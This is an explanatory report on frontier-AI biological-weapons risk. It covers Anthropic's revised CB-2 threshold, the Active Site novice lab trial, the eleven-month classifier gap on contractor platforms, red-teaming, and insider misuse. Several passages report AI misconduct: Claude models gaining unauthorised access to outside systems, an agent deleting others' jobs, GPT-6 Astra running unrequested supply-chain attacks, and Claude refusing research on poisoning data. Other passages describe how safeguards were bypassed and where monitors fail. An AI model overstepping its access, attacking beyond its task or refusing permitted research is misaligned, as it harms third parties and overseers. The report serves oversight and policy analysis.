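Before the change, the threshold was whether a model could significantly help actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the current version, the model has to "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing such weapons. It would have to let a well-resourced team get from design to deployment without the world-leading specialist, one of a small number, whom the team would otherwise have needed to recruit. The policy's footnotes suggest that "small number" means hundreds,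 and that "well-resourced" might mean millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes. The footnotes also set the baseline for comparison as a world with only the best AI of 2023, so that the standard doesn't weaken as other companies' models improve.

To cross the threshold under the new wording, a model has to do what a rare expert would have done, and giving a team significant help is no longer enough. But the weapon it enables can now be somewhat less destructive. The February report covered damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the current policy counts weapons with consequences comparable to the pandemic's or worse.

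For Mythos 5, the more demanding part probably matters more. In February, Anthropic cleared Opus 4.6 by saying that it couldn't give uplift to well-resourced actors making novel weapons. In June, it said that Mythos 5 could give significant uplift to well-resourced actors. That statement didn't specify novel weapons, and the earlier threshold assumed a worse catastrophe, so Mythos 5 wouldn't necessarily have crossed that threshold. But the argument that cleared Opus 4.6 would have been much harder to make for Mythos 5.

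Anthropic says in its changelog that the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks changes to companies' policies, says Anthropic regards the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision. There is a reasonable case for the new version, because almost any good research tool gives a skilled team some help, and "significantly" leaves a lot of room for interpretation. Whether a team can do without a particular kind of specialist is a more definite question, though it is expensive to test. Still, the revision is more than a clarification, because it changes what kind of evidence would count.

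Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that a model replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about considering only that one. A model might also make novel weapons easier to develop by, for example, letting a team try many more ideas. He also expects AI companies to change or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He would let them relax a rule in some cases, but wants a much higher bar for doing so, especially when a decision is pending. Setting a threshold in advance is meant to commit a company to a response before it has a product waiting to ship.

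Mowshowitz also expects that if a model were obviously dangerous but technically below the threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. That makes the thresholds less arbitrary in practice than they look on paper, but it also means the public is relying more on the company's judgement than on its written rules.

### Who marks the tests

A developer normally chooses the tests, hires the testers, sets the threshold and decides whether the results meet it. It also has a commercial interest in the outcome. Hiring outsiders only partly addresses this conflict of interest. Deloitte graded the plans in the Claude Opus 4 trial, for instance, but Anthropic still decided what the scores meant for the release.

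There is more evidence to check for Anthropic than for most developers. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of seven developers lists a planning trial for Anthropic and none for the other six, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gupta and colleagues cite a review that found no developer's model report met a standard set of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. They also say Anthropic's assessments lack control groups, which doesn't fit the Opus 4 trial. The company responsible for acting on their own study's findings helped produce the study.

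Outside reviewers on LessWrong, working from published evidence, agree with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 probably doesn't cross CB-2. They are much less satisfied with how the company reached that conclusion, which it based mostly on a few experts' opinions of the model's strategic judgement, original ideas and technical guidance. They found no new automated test for CB-2 since the end of May. They doubt that slow expert assessments can keep up as models improve faster and companies have less time to test them before release.

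Their strongest complaint is that Anthropic disclosed no third-party assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outside organisations a near-final version to examine for other dangers, such as the model acting on its own. Anthropic has used outside testers in biology before. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists red-teaming with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models.

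Voluntary thresholds have still had some effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 post about its rewritten policy, credits the earlier version with pushing the company to develop better classifiers for blocking chemical and biological content. That is Anthropic's own assessment, but the classifiers exist, and the company had committed in advance to developing them.

SecureBio, an outside organization, reviewed a recent Anthropic Risk Report, and the LessWrong reviewers want the same kind of assessment for every major model. The assessor would see all the private data behind the company's verdict, ask follow-up questions and publish its own conclusions. It would not have to publish the dangerous answers, which are the main reason so much of the evidence is secret.

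## Does the help work in a laboratory?

AI help has so far made little measurable difference to beginners in a laboratory. In the only large trial, people who could consult mid-2025 AI models were no more likely to finish a set of virus-making exercises than people who had only the internet. But the trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, and it didn't test 2026 models or trained scientists.

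### From an answer to a weapon

Even if a helpful-only model answers the request for help with a pathogen correctly and in full, the person who asked still has only text. In an October 2026 interview published by RAND, Steph Guerra, who leads the think tank's work on AI and biotechnology, said an attacker would still have to obtain the materials, design, build and test the agent, turn it into a weapon, and release it. She said there are technical, operational and motivational barriers all along the way.

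Failure at any stage can end the attempt, so help with only one stage has limited value. If someone had a 50% chance of success at each of five independent stages, they would complete all five about 3% of the time. Guaranteeing success at one stage would raise that to only about 6%. The real odds are unknown, and a model might help with several stages at once, but a big improvement in one skill doesn't raise the chance of an attack by the same amount.

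No public test has covered the whole process. According to Hindustan Times, no study has assessed whether AI could help someone keep producing an agent for long enough to weaponise it at scale. Published experiments have also used harmless organisms, which may need different handling from dangerous ones. A more realistic test, in which researchers made parts of a biological weapon to show that AI helps, would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons. Laboratory trials therefore cover only the middle of the process and use safe substitutes.

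### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these trials, held in the summer of 2025 at Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly gave 77 of them access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 access to the internet with AI tools blocked.

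Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus made up the "core sequence", which stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless, and the researchers kept the tasks biologically separate so that the products couldn't be combined into anything dangerous.

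Nobody taught the participants how to do the work. They received a goal, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of materials that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The AI group could use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the trial ended. None of the models had safety classifiers switched on. But the paper doesn't say that anyone had removed their refusal training, so it would be wrong to call this a trial of helpful-only models. Refusal training probably mattered less here than it would in a real attack, because models that have it normally help with routine laboratory work on harmless materials.

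The numbers who succeeded were:

| Task | AI and internet (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 63 (82%) | 59 (78%) |
| Growing cells | 53 (69%) | 42 (55%) |
| Assembling DNA | 12 (16%) | 14 (18%) |
| Producing a virus | 14 (18%) | 9 (12%) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10%) | 5 (7%) |
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |

The researchers registered completion of the core sequence as their main outcome before the trial began. The AI group did slightly worse on it, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was significant either. The closest was in growing cells (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on that task was significant (80% in the AI group against 63% in the other), but the researchers made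 several comparisons and did not adjust for that.

After the study, the researchers also lowered the standard for producing a virus to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material they had supplied made the original standard unrealistic. They did this before they knew who had been in which group, so they couldn't have chosen the new level to favour one group.

### What four and five successes can show

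So few people finished the core sequence that the trial couldn't establish much about it. Two more successes in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

The internet group had five successes, so the AI group would have needed about 13, roughly 2.6 times the internet group's rate, for the difference to be significant under the researchers' test. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. The trial's failure to find uplift is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

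When planning the study, the researchers assumed that 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would complete the core tasks, many more than actually did. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events) expected 27% and 12%. The forecasters overestimated both how well novices would do without AI and how much AI would help.

After seeing how few people finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was about 86%. This estimate uses more of the data than the main comparison, but the researchers didn't plan it in advance, and its interval includes the possibility of no benefit. The main comparison's interval has the same upper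 limit by coincidence.

The estimated improvement for the core sequence from the same statistical model was 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Applying the 1.42 to each of the three core tasks would wrongly suggest that AI made the whole sequence almost three times as likely to succeed.

There are also signs of partial progress. When the researchers divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. These aren't 21 independent results, because anyone who reaches a late step has normally completed the earlier ones. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the overall pattern as a positive trend that didn't reach statistical significance, which seems fair. The trial makes it unlikely that mid-2025 models help novices a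 great deal, but quite plausible that they help modestly.

The trial led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat, according to a post by Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, for METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also asked forecasters about a future repeat of the trial. They thought that if it found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely. They evidently expected other obstacles to offset much of the uplift.

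### Why the models didn't help more

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), the Scale AI study of written questions, found that novices gained substantially from using models. One explanation for the difference from the laboratory trial is that lab work demands manual skill, which text can't supply. Another is that the models in the trial gave bad advice. Better models could change the laboratory result a lot if bad advice was the main problem, but might change it little if the main problem was manual skill.

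There is good evidence that the models gave bad advice. Joe Torres, the trial's other senior author, told Hindustan Times that they would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but assembling DNA also required them to analyse sequences and recommend particular materials, and they frequently got these wrong. Participants with AI asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to ask for the correct ones.

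*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a further analysis of the participants' transcripts by SecureBio and RAND. It finds that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, and concludes that a lack of hands-on skill wasn't the only barrier. Its chart shows that the 2026 models gave more accurate advice than the mid-2025 ones, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

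The participants also had trouble using the models effectively, despite four hours of training that covered how to write prompts. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. But people who uploaded more images or used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos can show details that a written description leaves out.

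Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants in the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping them, while those in the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped. People evidently expected more from the models before they had to rely on them.

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial using 2026 models. Hindustan Times reported that Active Site planned to release the results of a follow-up trial later in 2026, and that Torres thought newer models were less likely to invent plausible but incorrect sequences. More accurate advice would remove one cause of failure, but only a trial can show how many more people would finish.

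### Smaller trials

Two pilot studies with far fewer people had slightly different results. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five could use OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and five could use only the internet. All ten had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein, a precursor of insulin.

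Three of the five people with o1 completed the experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with o1 and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other. Even if o1 made no difference, chance would produce a first-attempt result at least this favorable to the AI group about a quarter of the time. Specialists helped participants who got stuck, which makes it harder to know what either group could have achieved without that help. The paper doesn't specify which safeguards the model had.

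The researchers' observations are more informative than the score. In an earlier version of the study, a model that could see and speak repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but people complained that its long, detailed answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that studies of this kind should focus on how AI changes what people do, because even a well-run trial is unlikely to have enough participants for a firm statistical answer.

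Anthropic ran its own preliminary trial in 2024, testing eight people on basic laboratory procedures. It found no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, so there was little room for a model to help. Anthropic took the result as a hint that hands-on knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many experts had suggested, but acknowledged that the trial was very small and the procedures fairly simple.

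### Is hands-on knowledge the real barrier?

Biologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for know-how that people acquire by doing something and find hard to write down. Michael Imperiale, an emeritus professor of microbiology and immunology at the University of Michigan, is among those who think the practical side is a serious obstacle. He told Hindustan Times that producing a deadly agent takes not only the right genetic material but also practice in troubleshooting delicate experiments.

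By contrast, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments create a false sense of security by giving too much weight to tacit knowledge. One of its examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who did complex chemical work to build a bomb. From this case and past efforts to document laboratory procedures, the paper identifies elements of success in technical projects that a model can put into words. As further evidence, it reports that three models from 2024 all gave accurate guidance in the RAND demonstration mentioned earlier.

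Their argument usefully corrects the idea that language models can't, by definition, convey tacit knowledge. Much of it is knowledge that an expert could explain but nobody has written down in a protocol. But we can infer little from one successful bomb-maker about how often such attempts succeed, because people who fail attract less attention. The conversations with models also tested only the guidance, not whether a novice could use it. Brent and McKelvey are scientists who could recognise a good answer, whereas Active Site's novices had to act on answers they couldn't judge, and most failed even with newer models.

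The Active Site results don't fully fit Imperiale's view either. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, so the researchers expected it to be hard for people without a teacher, but more than half of the internet group managed it. Far fewer people succeeded at assembling DNA, where a big part of the difficulty was choosing the right materials, a problem that better advice might have fixed.

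In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, published by SecureBio in October 2026, Jia, Bostock and Mak go further. They and their colleagues, who have about 60 years of laboratory experience between them, argue that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. They warn against relying on people's inexperience to prevent misuse. That is sensible policy, since people can gain experience and nobody can stop them from practising ordinary techniques. But practice may still be difficult, and someone who has learned the basic skills separately may not be able to combine them.

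Active Site didn't test that last step. Participants never used the product of one task to complete the next, and the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to find. On the other hand, 39 four-hour sessions amount to about a month of full-time work, and a determined attacker could practise for much longer. Righetti told Hindustan Times that people shouldn't dismiss the fact that some novices succeeded at all.

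### Does a null result for novices apply to trained scientists?

We can learn very little about trained virologists from the trial, which tested whether AI could give beginners skills they lacked. Virologists already have many of those skills and might want help with something else, such as diagnosing an unusual failure or working in a neighbouring speciality.

Scientists are also better than novices at spotting bad advice. Hong and colleagues suggest this is one reason their results differ from demonstrations in which AI systems helped trained researchers work faster.

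The same relative uplift also adds more to an expert's chance of success than to a novice's, because the expert starts higher. If AI multiplied everyone's chance by 1.4, a novice's would rise from 6.6% to about 9%, and a specialist's from 50% to 70%. These numbers are illustrative, and a specialist could easily gain less in relative terms because they have less left to learn. Even so, a modest relative gain for someone already close to succeeding could matter more than a large one for someone who is not.

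The researchers checked whether participants with more biology experience benefited more from AI when growing cells, and found no clear difference. But 84% of the participants scored 10 or less on a 30-point scale of experience. The comparison was mostly between beginners and slightly more experienced beginners, so it can't show how much a postdoctoral researcher would gain.

No one appears to have published a controlled laboratory trial of how much AI helps trained scientists, although Anthropic's trials with PhD-level participants found large gains in planning. METR explains why a laboratory trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. Expert teams are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the work is new than when a standard procedure exists. Research closer to real weapons also needs stricter oversight.

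The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one of the leading sets of biology test questions. Righetti thinks the main shortage is of people who can organise such studies, not of money, and proposes running one about every six months. Developers often release a model only days or weeks after finishing it, and four new frontier models came out during his trial. He therefore wants companies to have safeguards ready before a trial shows that they are needed.

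## Who questions these models during development, and what do they ask?

Many people use a frontier model during its development, and most of them ask about ordinary things. The developer's staff use it for coding and research. Red-teamers and government institutes test it, sometimes by requesting help that the finished product should refuse. At Anthropic, the largest group by far is human-feedback contractors, outside workers who chat with a model or rate its answers to produce training data. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that about 50,000 of them had access to the company's models during eleven months when its biological classifiers did not cover their conversations.

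### Research staff

Researchers and engineers use new models heavily, often handing whole tasks to AI agents. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

Staff may be the only people who ever use a model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, an internal system that appears more powerful than Mythos. Anthropic had not put Model 2 through its full set of pre-release tests. Mowshowitz recounts that it did hold a shorter review before staff began using the model, and started with parts of the company that had better controls.

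A few teams deliberately ask about weapons, using the versions with reduced refusals. Other staff can run into refusals much as a customer would. In one controlled experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that would make a model misbehave. Claude was willing to improve existing methods but not to invent new ones. The company discovered this three days later, when someone read the notebook. Mowshowitz has some sympathy for Claude because the request could have served harmful purposes as well as research.

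AI systems check far more of this activity than people do. One monitor examines the agents' actions before they take effect, and in August it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviews the work afterwards and flags one or two transcripts per thousand. About 50 high-priority cases a week reach human reviewers.

These monitors look mainly for a model that deceives its user, sabotages a task or weakens security. They might not flag a helpful-only model that answers an employee's questions about a pathogen, because the model is doing what the employee asked. The monitors also don't cover all use. In one incident, an employee whose AI use Anthropic wasn't monitoring gave an agent an open-ended task on computers with access to very sensitive resources. The company noticed because the agent deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident.

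### Red-teamers

Red-teamers ask the most alarming questions, and companies have paid experts to do this for years. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work over six months with leading biosecurity experts, who tested whether the company's model would help someone design and acquire biological weapons. They used a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that Anthropic ran on its public product. They had to learn how to get past the model's refusals, which suggests that its refusal training was still in place.

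In most areas the model only occasionally gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers, but in some it did so frequently. Anthropic thought a model without safeguards would probably give a bad actor only a little help at that point, but that this help was growing fairly fast and could become a real risk within two or three years. It kept the detailed findings confidential but shared them with governments and other AI developers. Confidentiality is still common in this work, as in David Relman's agreement with the company that hired him. The public usually has to rely on the developer's summary of what a tester asked and what the model answered.

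Testers often measure a model's hacking ability without its outer filters. In a typical exercise, they give the model a fictional scenario and ask it to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic says it is standard to run these tests without the cyber safeguards that its released models have.

A developer may have transcripts that nobody has read. In four such exercises, all built by the same outside partner, a configuration error connected Claude models to the real internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August.

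Outside reviewers may see much less than the company does. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it. They say that Anthropic redacted nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. For the hacking incidents, Anthropic has agreed to much broader access. METR's investigators can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with them. The first agreement runs for eight weeks.

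### Government institutes

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models with their filters on and off. When the filters are on, one of its aims is to find ways past them. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's August report that AISI finds such weaknesses much better than the company's other methods do.

AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model carried out a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they rely on. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%, according to a September 2026 article in The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. Switching off the classifiers doesn't remove refusal training, so these figures aren't for a helpful-only model.

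Government testers and developers may examine the test transcripts. After AISI reported an incident in its tests of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic said it planned to assess the model's behaviour in the transcripts too. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also red-teamed a Claude model.

### Human-feedback contractors

Contractors don't need to be scientists or security specialists. Some only rate a fixed set of answers, but the vast majority of Anthropic's contractors could hold open-ended conversations and ask about anything. Outside vendors vetted them, and according to Anthropic's report, many vendors "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 threat actors are the less skilled of the two kinds of attacker Anthropic plans for.

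In May 2025, Anthropic first deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. From then until April 2026, those classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. That traffic came to about 133 million exchanges, an average of roughly 2,700 for each of the 50,000 people with access. The company disclosed the gap in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026.

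The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both blocking and the logging that would have alerted reviewers to dangerous conversations. If only the blocking had failed, alerts would have piled up and someone might have asked why. With logging off too, reviewers saw no alerts, just as they would have if nobody had asked dangerous questions. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it could search them later.

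The setting also implies that Anthropic lets some of its own staff use models without these classifiers. That is reasonable for a small team studying dangerous capabilities. The mistake was giving the same access to tens of thousands of people whom other companies had hired and vetted.

### Which models the contractors were using

Refusal training is separate from the classifiers, so the gap doesn't mean that 50,000 people had helpful-only models. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists harmlessness training among the protections for its less capable models, and real-time classifiers among the extra protections for its more capable ones. A finished model could therefore still have refused a contractor who asked for help with a pathogen, but if it had answered, no filter would have caught the answer.

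It is less clear how much refusal training each model in the 133 million exchanges had. The Next Web identifies them only as models that should have had the biological safeguards. The first of these was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with refusal training. But developers also use human feedback to improve models still in training, and an unfinished version may refuse less reliably than the released one.

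Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* links the platforms to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Those models can't account for most of the traffic, because Anthropic released them in June 2026, two months after the gap closed. At most, contractors could have used early versions of them near the end of the gap.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the affected period for harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk:

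| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams on the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, though a few conversations could have served either legitimate or harmful research. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

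About 9 transcripts were flagged per million exchanges. The share of conversations flagged would be somewhat higher, since one conversation can contain several exchanges. Nearly all the apparently dangerous questions came from people whose job probably involved asking them. The 62 flagged transcripts that came from neither Anthropic's teams nor planned red-teaming amount to about one per two million exchanges.

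That is reassuring, but the red-teaming transcripts deserved more attention than they got. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that, before April 2026, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and The Next Web notes that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's questions would have looked like assigned work. Finding no misuse in 30 randomly chosen transcripts still leaves room, at 95% confidence, for misuse in up to about 35 of the 378. There may well have been none, but Anthropic had just searched 133 million exchanges and could easily have read the other 348 transcripts.

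Mowshowitz also questions how reassuring short conversations are. He accepts that long ones are probably more dangerous, but argues that a single exchange could do a lot to help someone stuck on one particular problem.

### What an automated search could miss

A search for harmful content works best when people say what they want, but they often don't. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says people rarely ask a model outright to build a biological weapon (Leong, 2026, *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*). The danger comes more from specialised help that adds up over time. Each request may look like legitimate research, and vaccine work often uses the same methods.

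Anthropic searched what people wrote, and The Next Web doesn't mention a similar search of the models' answers. If there wasn't one, Anthropic could have missed an innocent question that got a dangerous reply. Relman's account suggests this can happen, since the chatbot he tested gave him information he hadn't thought to ask for.

There is also no published figure for how many dangerous transcripts Sonnet 5 would miss. Researchers could estimate this by planting known dangerous transcripts among ordinary conversations and counting how many the model found. If it caught only half, the true number of dangerous transcripts from outside red-teaming and Anthropic's own teams would be about 124 instead of 62. That would still be a tiny share of the traffic, but one serious attempt could matter more than thousands of careless questions.

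A large search at Anthropic has already failed in a different way. In July, the company disclosed three of the hacking incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have had internet access. The automated search that collected those transcripts missed a set that should have been included, and that set contained the fourth incident. Anthropic found it in August while preparing material for METR.

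Members of Congress wrote to Anthropic about the first three incidents that month, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). In a follow-up letter, the office pressed the company on whether it could affirm that there were no others.

The company then ran a much broader search. It first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

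The biological search may be less likely to have left out a batch of transcripts, because Anthropic knew which platforms the gap had affected. But software can spot a web address more easily than a dangerous biology question, which can look just like one from a student.

### Contractors who reached Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip about a separate problem on the same platforms. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model directly. They then used models outside their assigned work.

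One of these was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described that month as its most capable frontier model. The contractors' route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview with no blocking by biological classifiers. This doesn't mean that the model lacked refusal training.

Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It reported that the contractors had not taken model weights, reached customer data or broken into its core networks. It also reviewed the logs and considered the risk low. Mowshowitz agrees that the contractors were unlikely to be pursuing a biological weapon. He would worry more that they were collecting the model's answers to train a competing model.

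The incident involved far fewer people than the eleven-month gap did, but those people had deliberately gone beyond what their employers had authorised. Anthropic deserves credit for responding quickly, though its response depended on somebody outside the company noticing first.

### Why Anthropic changed its February rating

Anthropic rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as very low in February 2026, while the classifier gap was still open. The company now says its assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". In August it revised the February rating to low, which is also its current rating ("low but not negligible" in Clubic's account).

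After the hacking incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) from very low to low. Some press coverage focused on this rating. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) distinguishes it from the revised weapons rating and connects the weapons rating to the classifier gap.

Anthropic raised the risk rating even though a review found no misuse, because the February rating relied on safeguards that the company thought were working, and on one large source of traffic they weren't. The company says the discovery points to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Mowshowitz thinks that is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him they had got around the classifiers, he would suspect that their request had never gone through them. Testing how well a filter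 resists clever requests would not reveal that problem.

The size of the change is hard to interpret because Mowshowitz finds no strict definition of "very low", "low" or "medium" in the report. The admission that the earlier assessment left out 50,000 people is more informative than the new label.

### What other developers disclose

Other developers have published details of some pre-release tests. OpenAI did so for GPT-4, and it has described its controls on internal use of GPT-6 Astra.

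Companies disclose much less about everyday internal traffic. The Next Web wrote in its article on the August report that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If that is right, OpenAI, Google and xAI have published no equivalent figures on how many contractors use models without filters, or how often those contractors' questions look dangerous. The lack of figures doesn't show that these companies have similar gaps, or that they have checked and found none. Anthropic says it disclosed its own failures partly to prompt other developers to check for theirs.

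Companies may also divide responsibility for this work differently. Mowshowitz recalls Elon Musk saying that xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety. If so, it is unclear whose job it would be to read the transcripts.

Anthropic's openness has limits too. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can require an outside review of a Risk Report but did not request one in August. Anthropic also completely redacted one incident from the section on misaligned models. An instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal documents reviewed that section at Anthropic's request and concluded that the company could have published an abstracted version of the incident. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair, but kept the redaction.

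Companies that disclose less can look safer than companies that disclose more. The August report moderately reassured Mowshowitz, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad but had not expected Anthropic to reveal them all. He says his view depends on Anthropic not having left out the worst ones.

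## How could a person, a company or a government misuse such a model?

A person would most likely misuse an unguarded model through access that someone gave them or failed to protect. The company that builds the model already has it, and a government could steal it or sign a contract for it. No one is publicly known to have used an unreleased model to develop a biological weapon, so the evidence comes from older cases that didn't involve AI, misuse of public models, and arguments about what each kind of user could gain.

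How someone would misuse such a model depends as much on their motive as on their access to it. A contagious pathogen is mostly useful to someone who wants to kill many people and doesn't care which ones. That describes a few individuals and extremist groups, some state weapons programmes, and hardly any companies. A company or government that wanted more power would probably ask an unguarded model for help with something else, such as hacking or surveillance.

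### Employees and other insiders

An employee with access to such a model may only have to ask it for dangerous help. Someone on a team that tests dangerous capabilities could want the answers for private reasons, such as a grievance, an extreme ideology or a payment from a foreign government.

Vetting helps, but some people get past it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) lists several Americans who misused their access to closely guarded secrets. Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, spied for Moscow on and off for more than 20 years. Ana Montes passed secrets to Cuba while she was a senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency. The paper uses the official definition of insider risk, which also covers unwitting harm, so an employee who carelessly left a helpful-only model open to others would count too.

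The closest biological precedent is the anthrax letters of September and October 2001, when someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI eventually concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone in sending them. Ivins was an expert on anthrax vaccines who had helped the FBI analyse evidence early in the case. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, so the case never went to trial.

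Some people dispute the FBI's conclusion. The bureau asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review its laboratory work. The council's committee reported in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the spores came from. Genetic tests were consistent with the spores having come from a flask that Ivins looked after, but the committee thought the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed. The FBI answered that it had relied on the whole investigation, not only the science. Some of Ivins's colleagues still doubted that he did it. The bureau had also spent years pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, before the government cleared him.

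If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted specialist who already had the skills, laboratory and material, so he wouldn't have needed a chatbot. Most people at an AI company have a powerful model but no laboratory and little training in biology, and the Active Site trial gives little reason to think that a mid-2025 model would have made up for what they lacked.

The precedent is more worrying when applied to people who have both a model and a laboratory. In February 2026, Anthropic said that one major life sciences company could use up to 10,000 exemptions from its biological classifiers, and that a few hundred people elsewhere had exemptions. The exemptions have a legitimate purpose, since the classifiers can interfere with ordinary research. Anthropic vets the organisations by hand, and since November 2025 it has given exemptions at large ones only to individual employees who need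 them. These scientists don't have helpful-only models, but if one of them wanted to do harm, they would have more of what an attacker needs than almost anyone at Anthropic.

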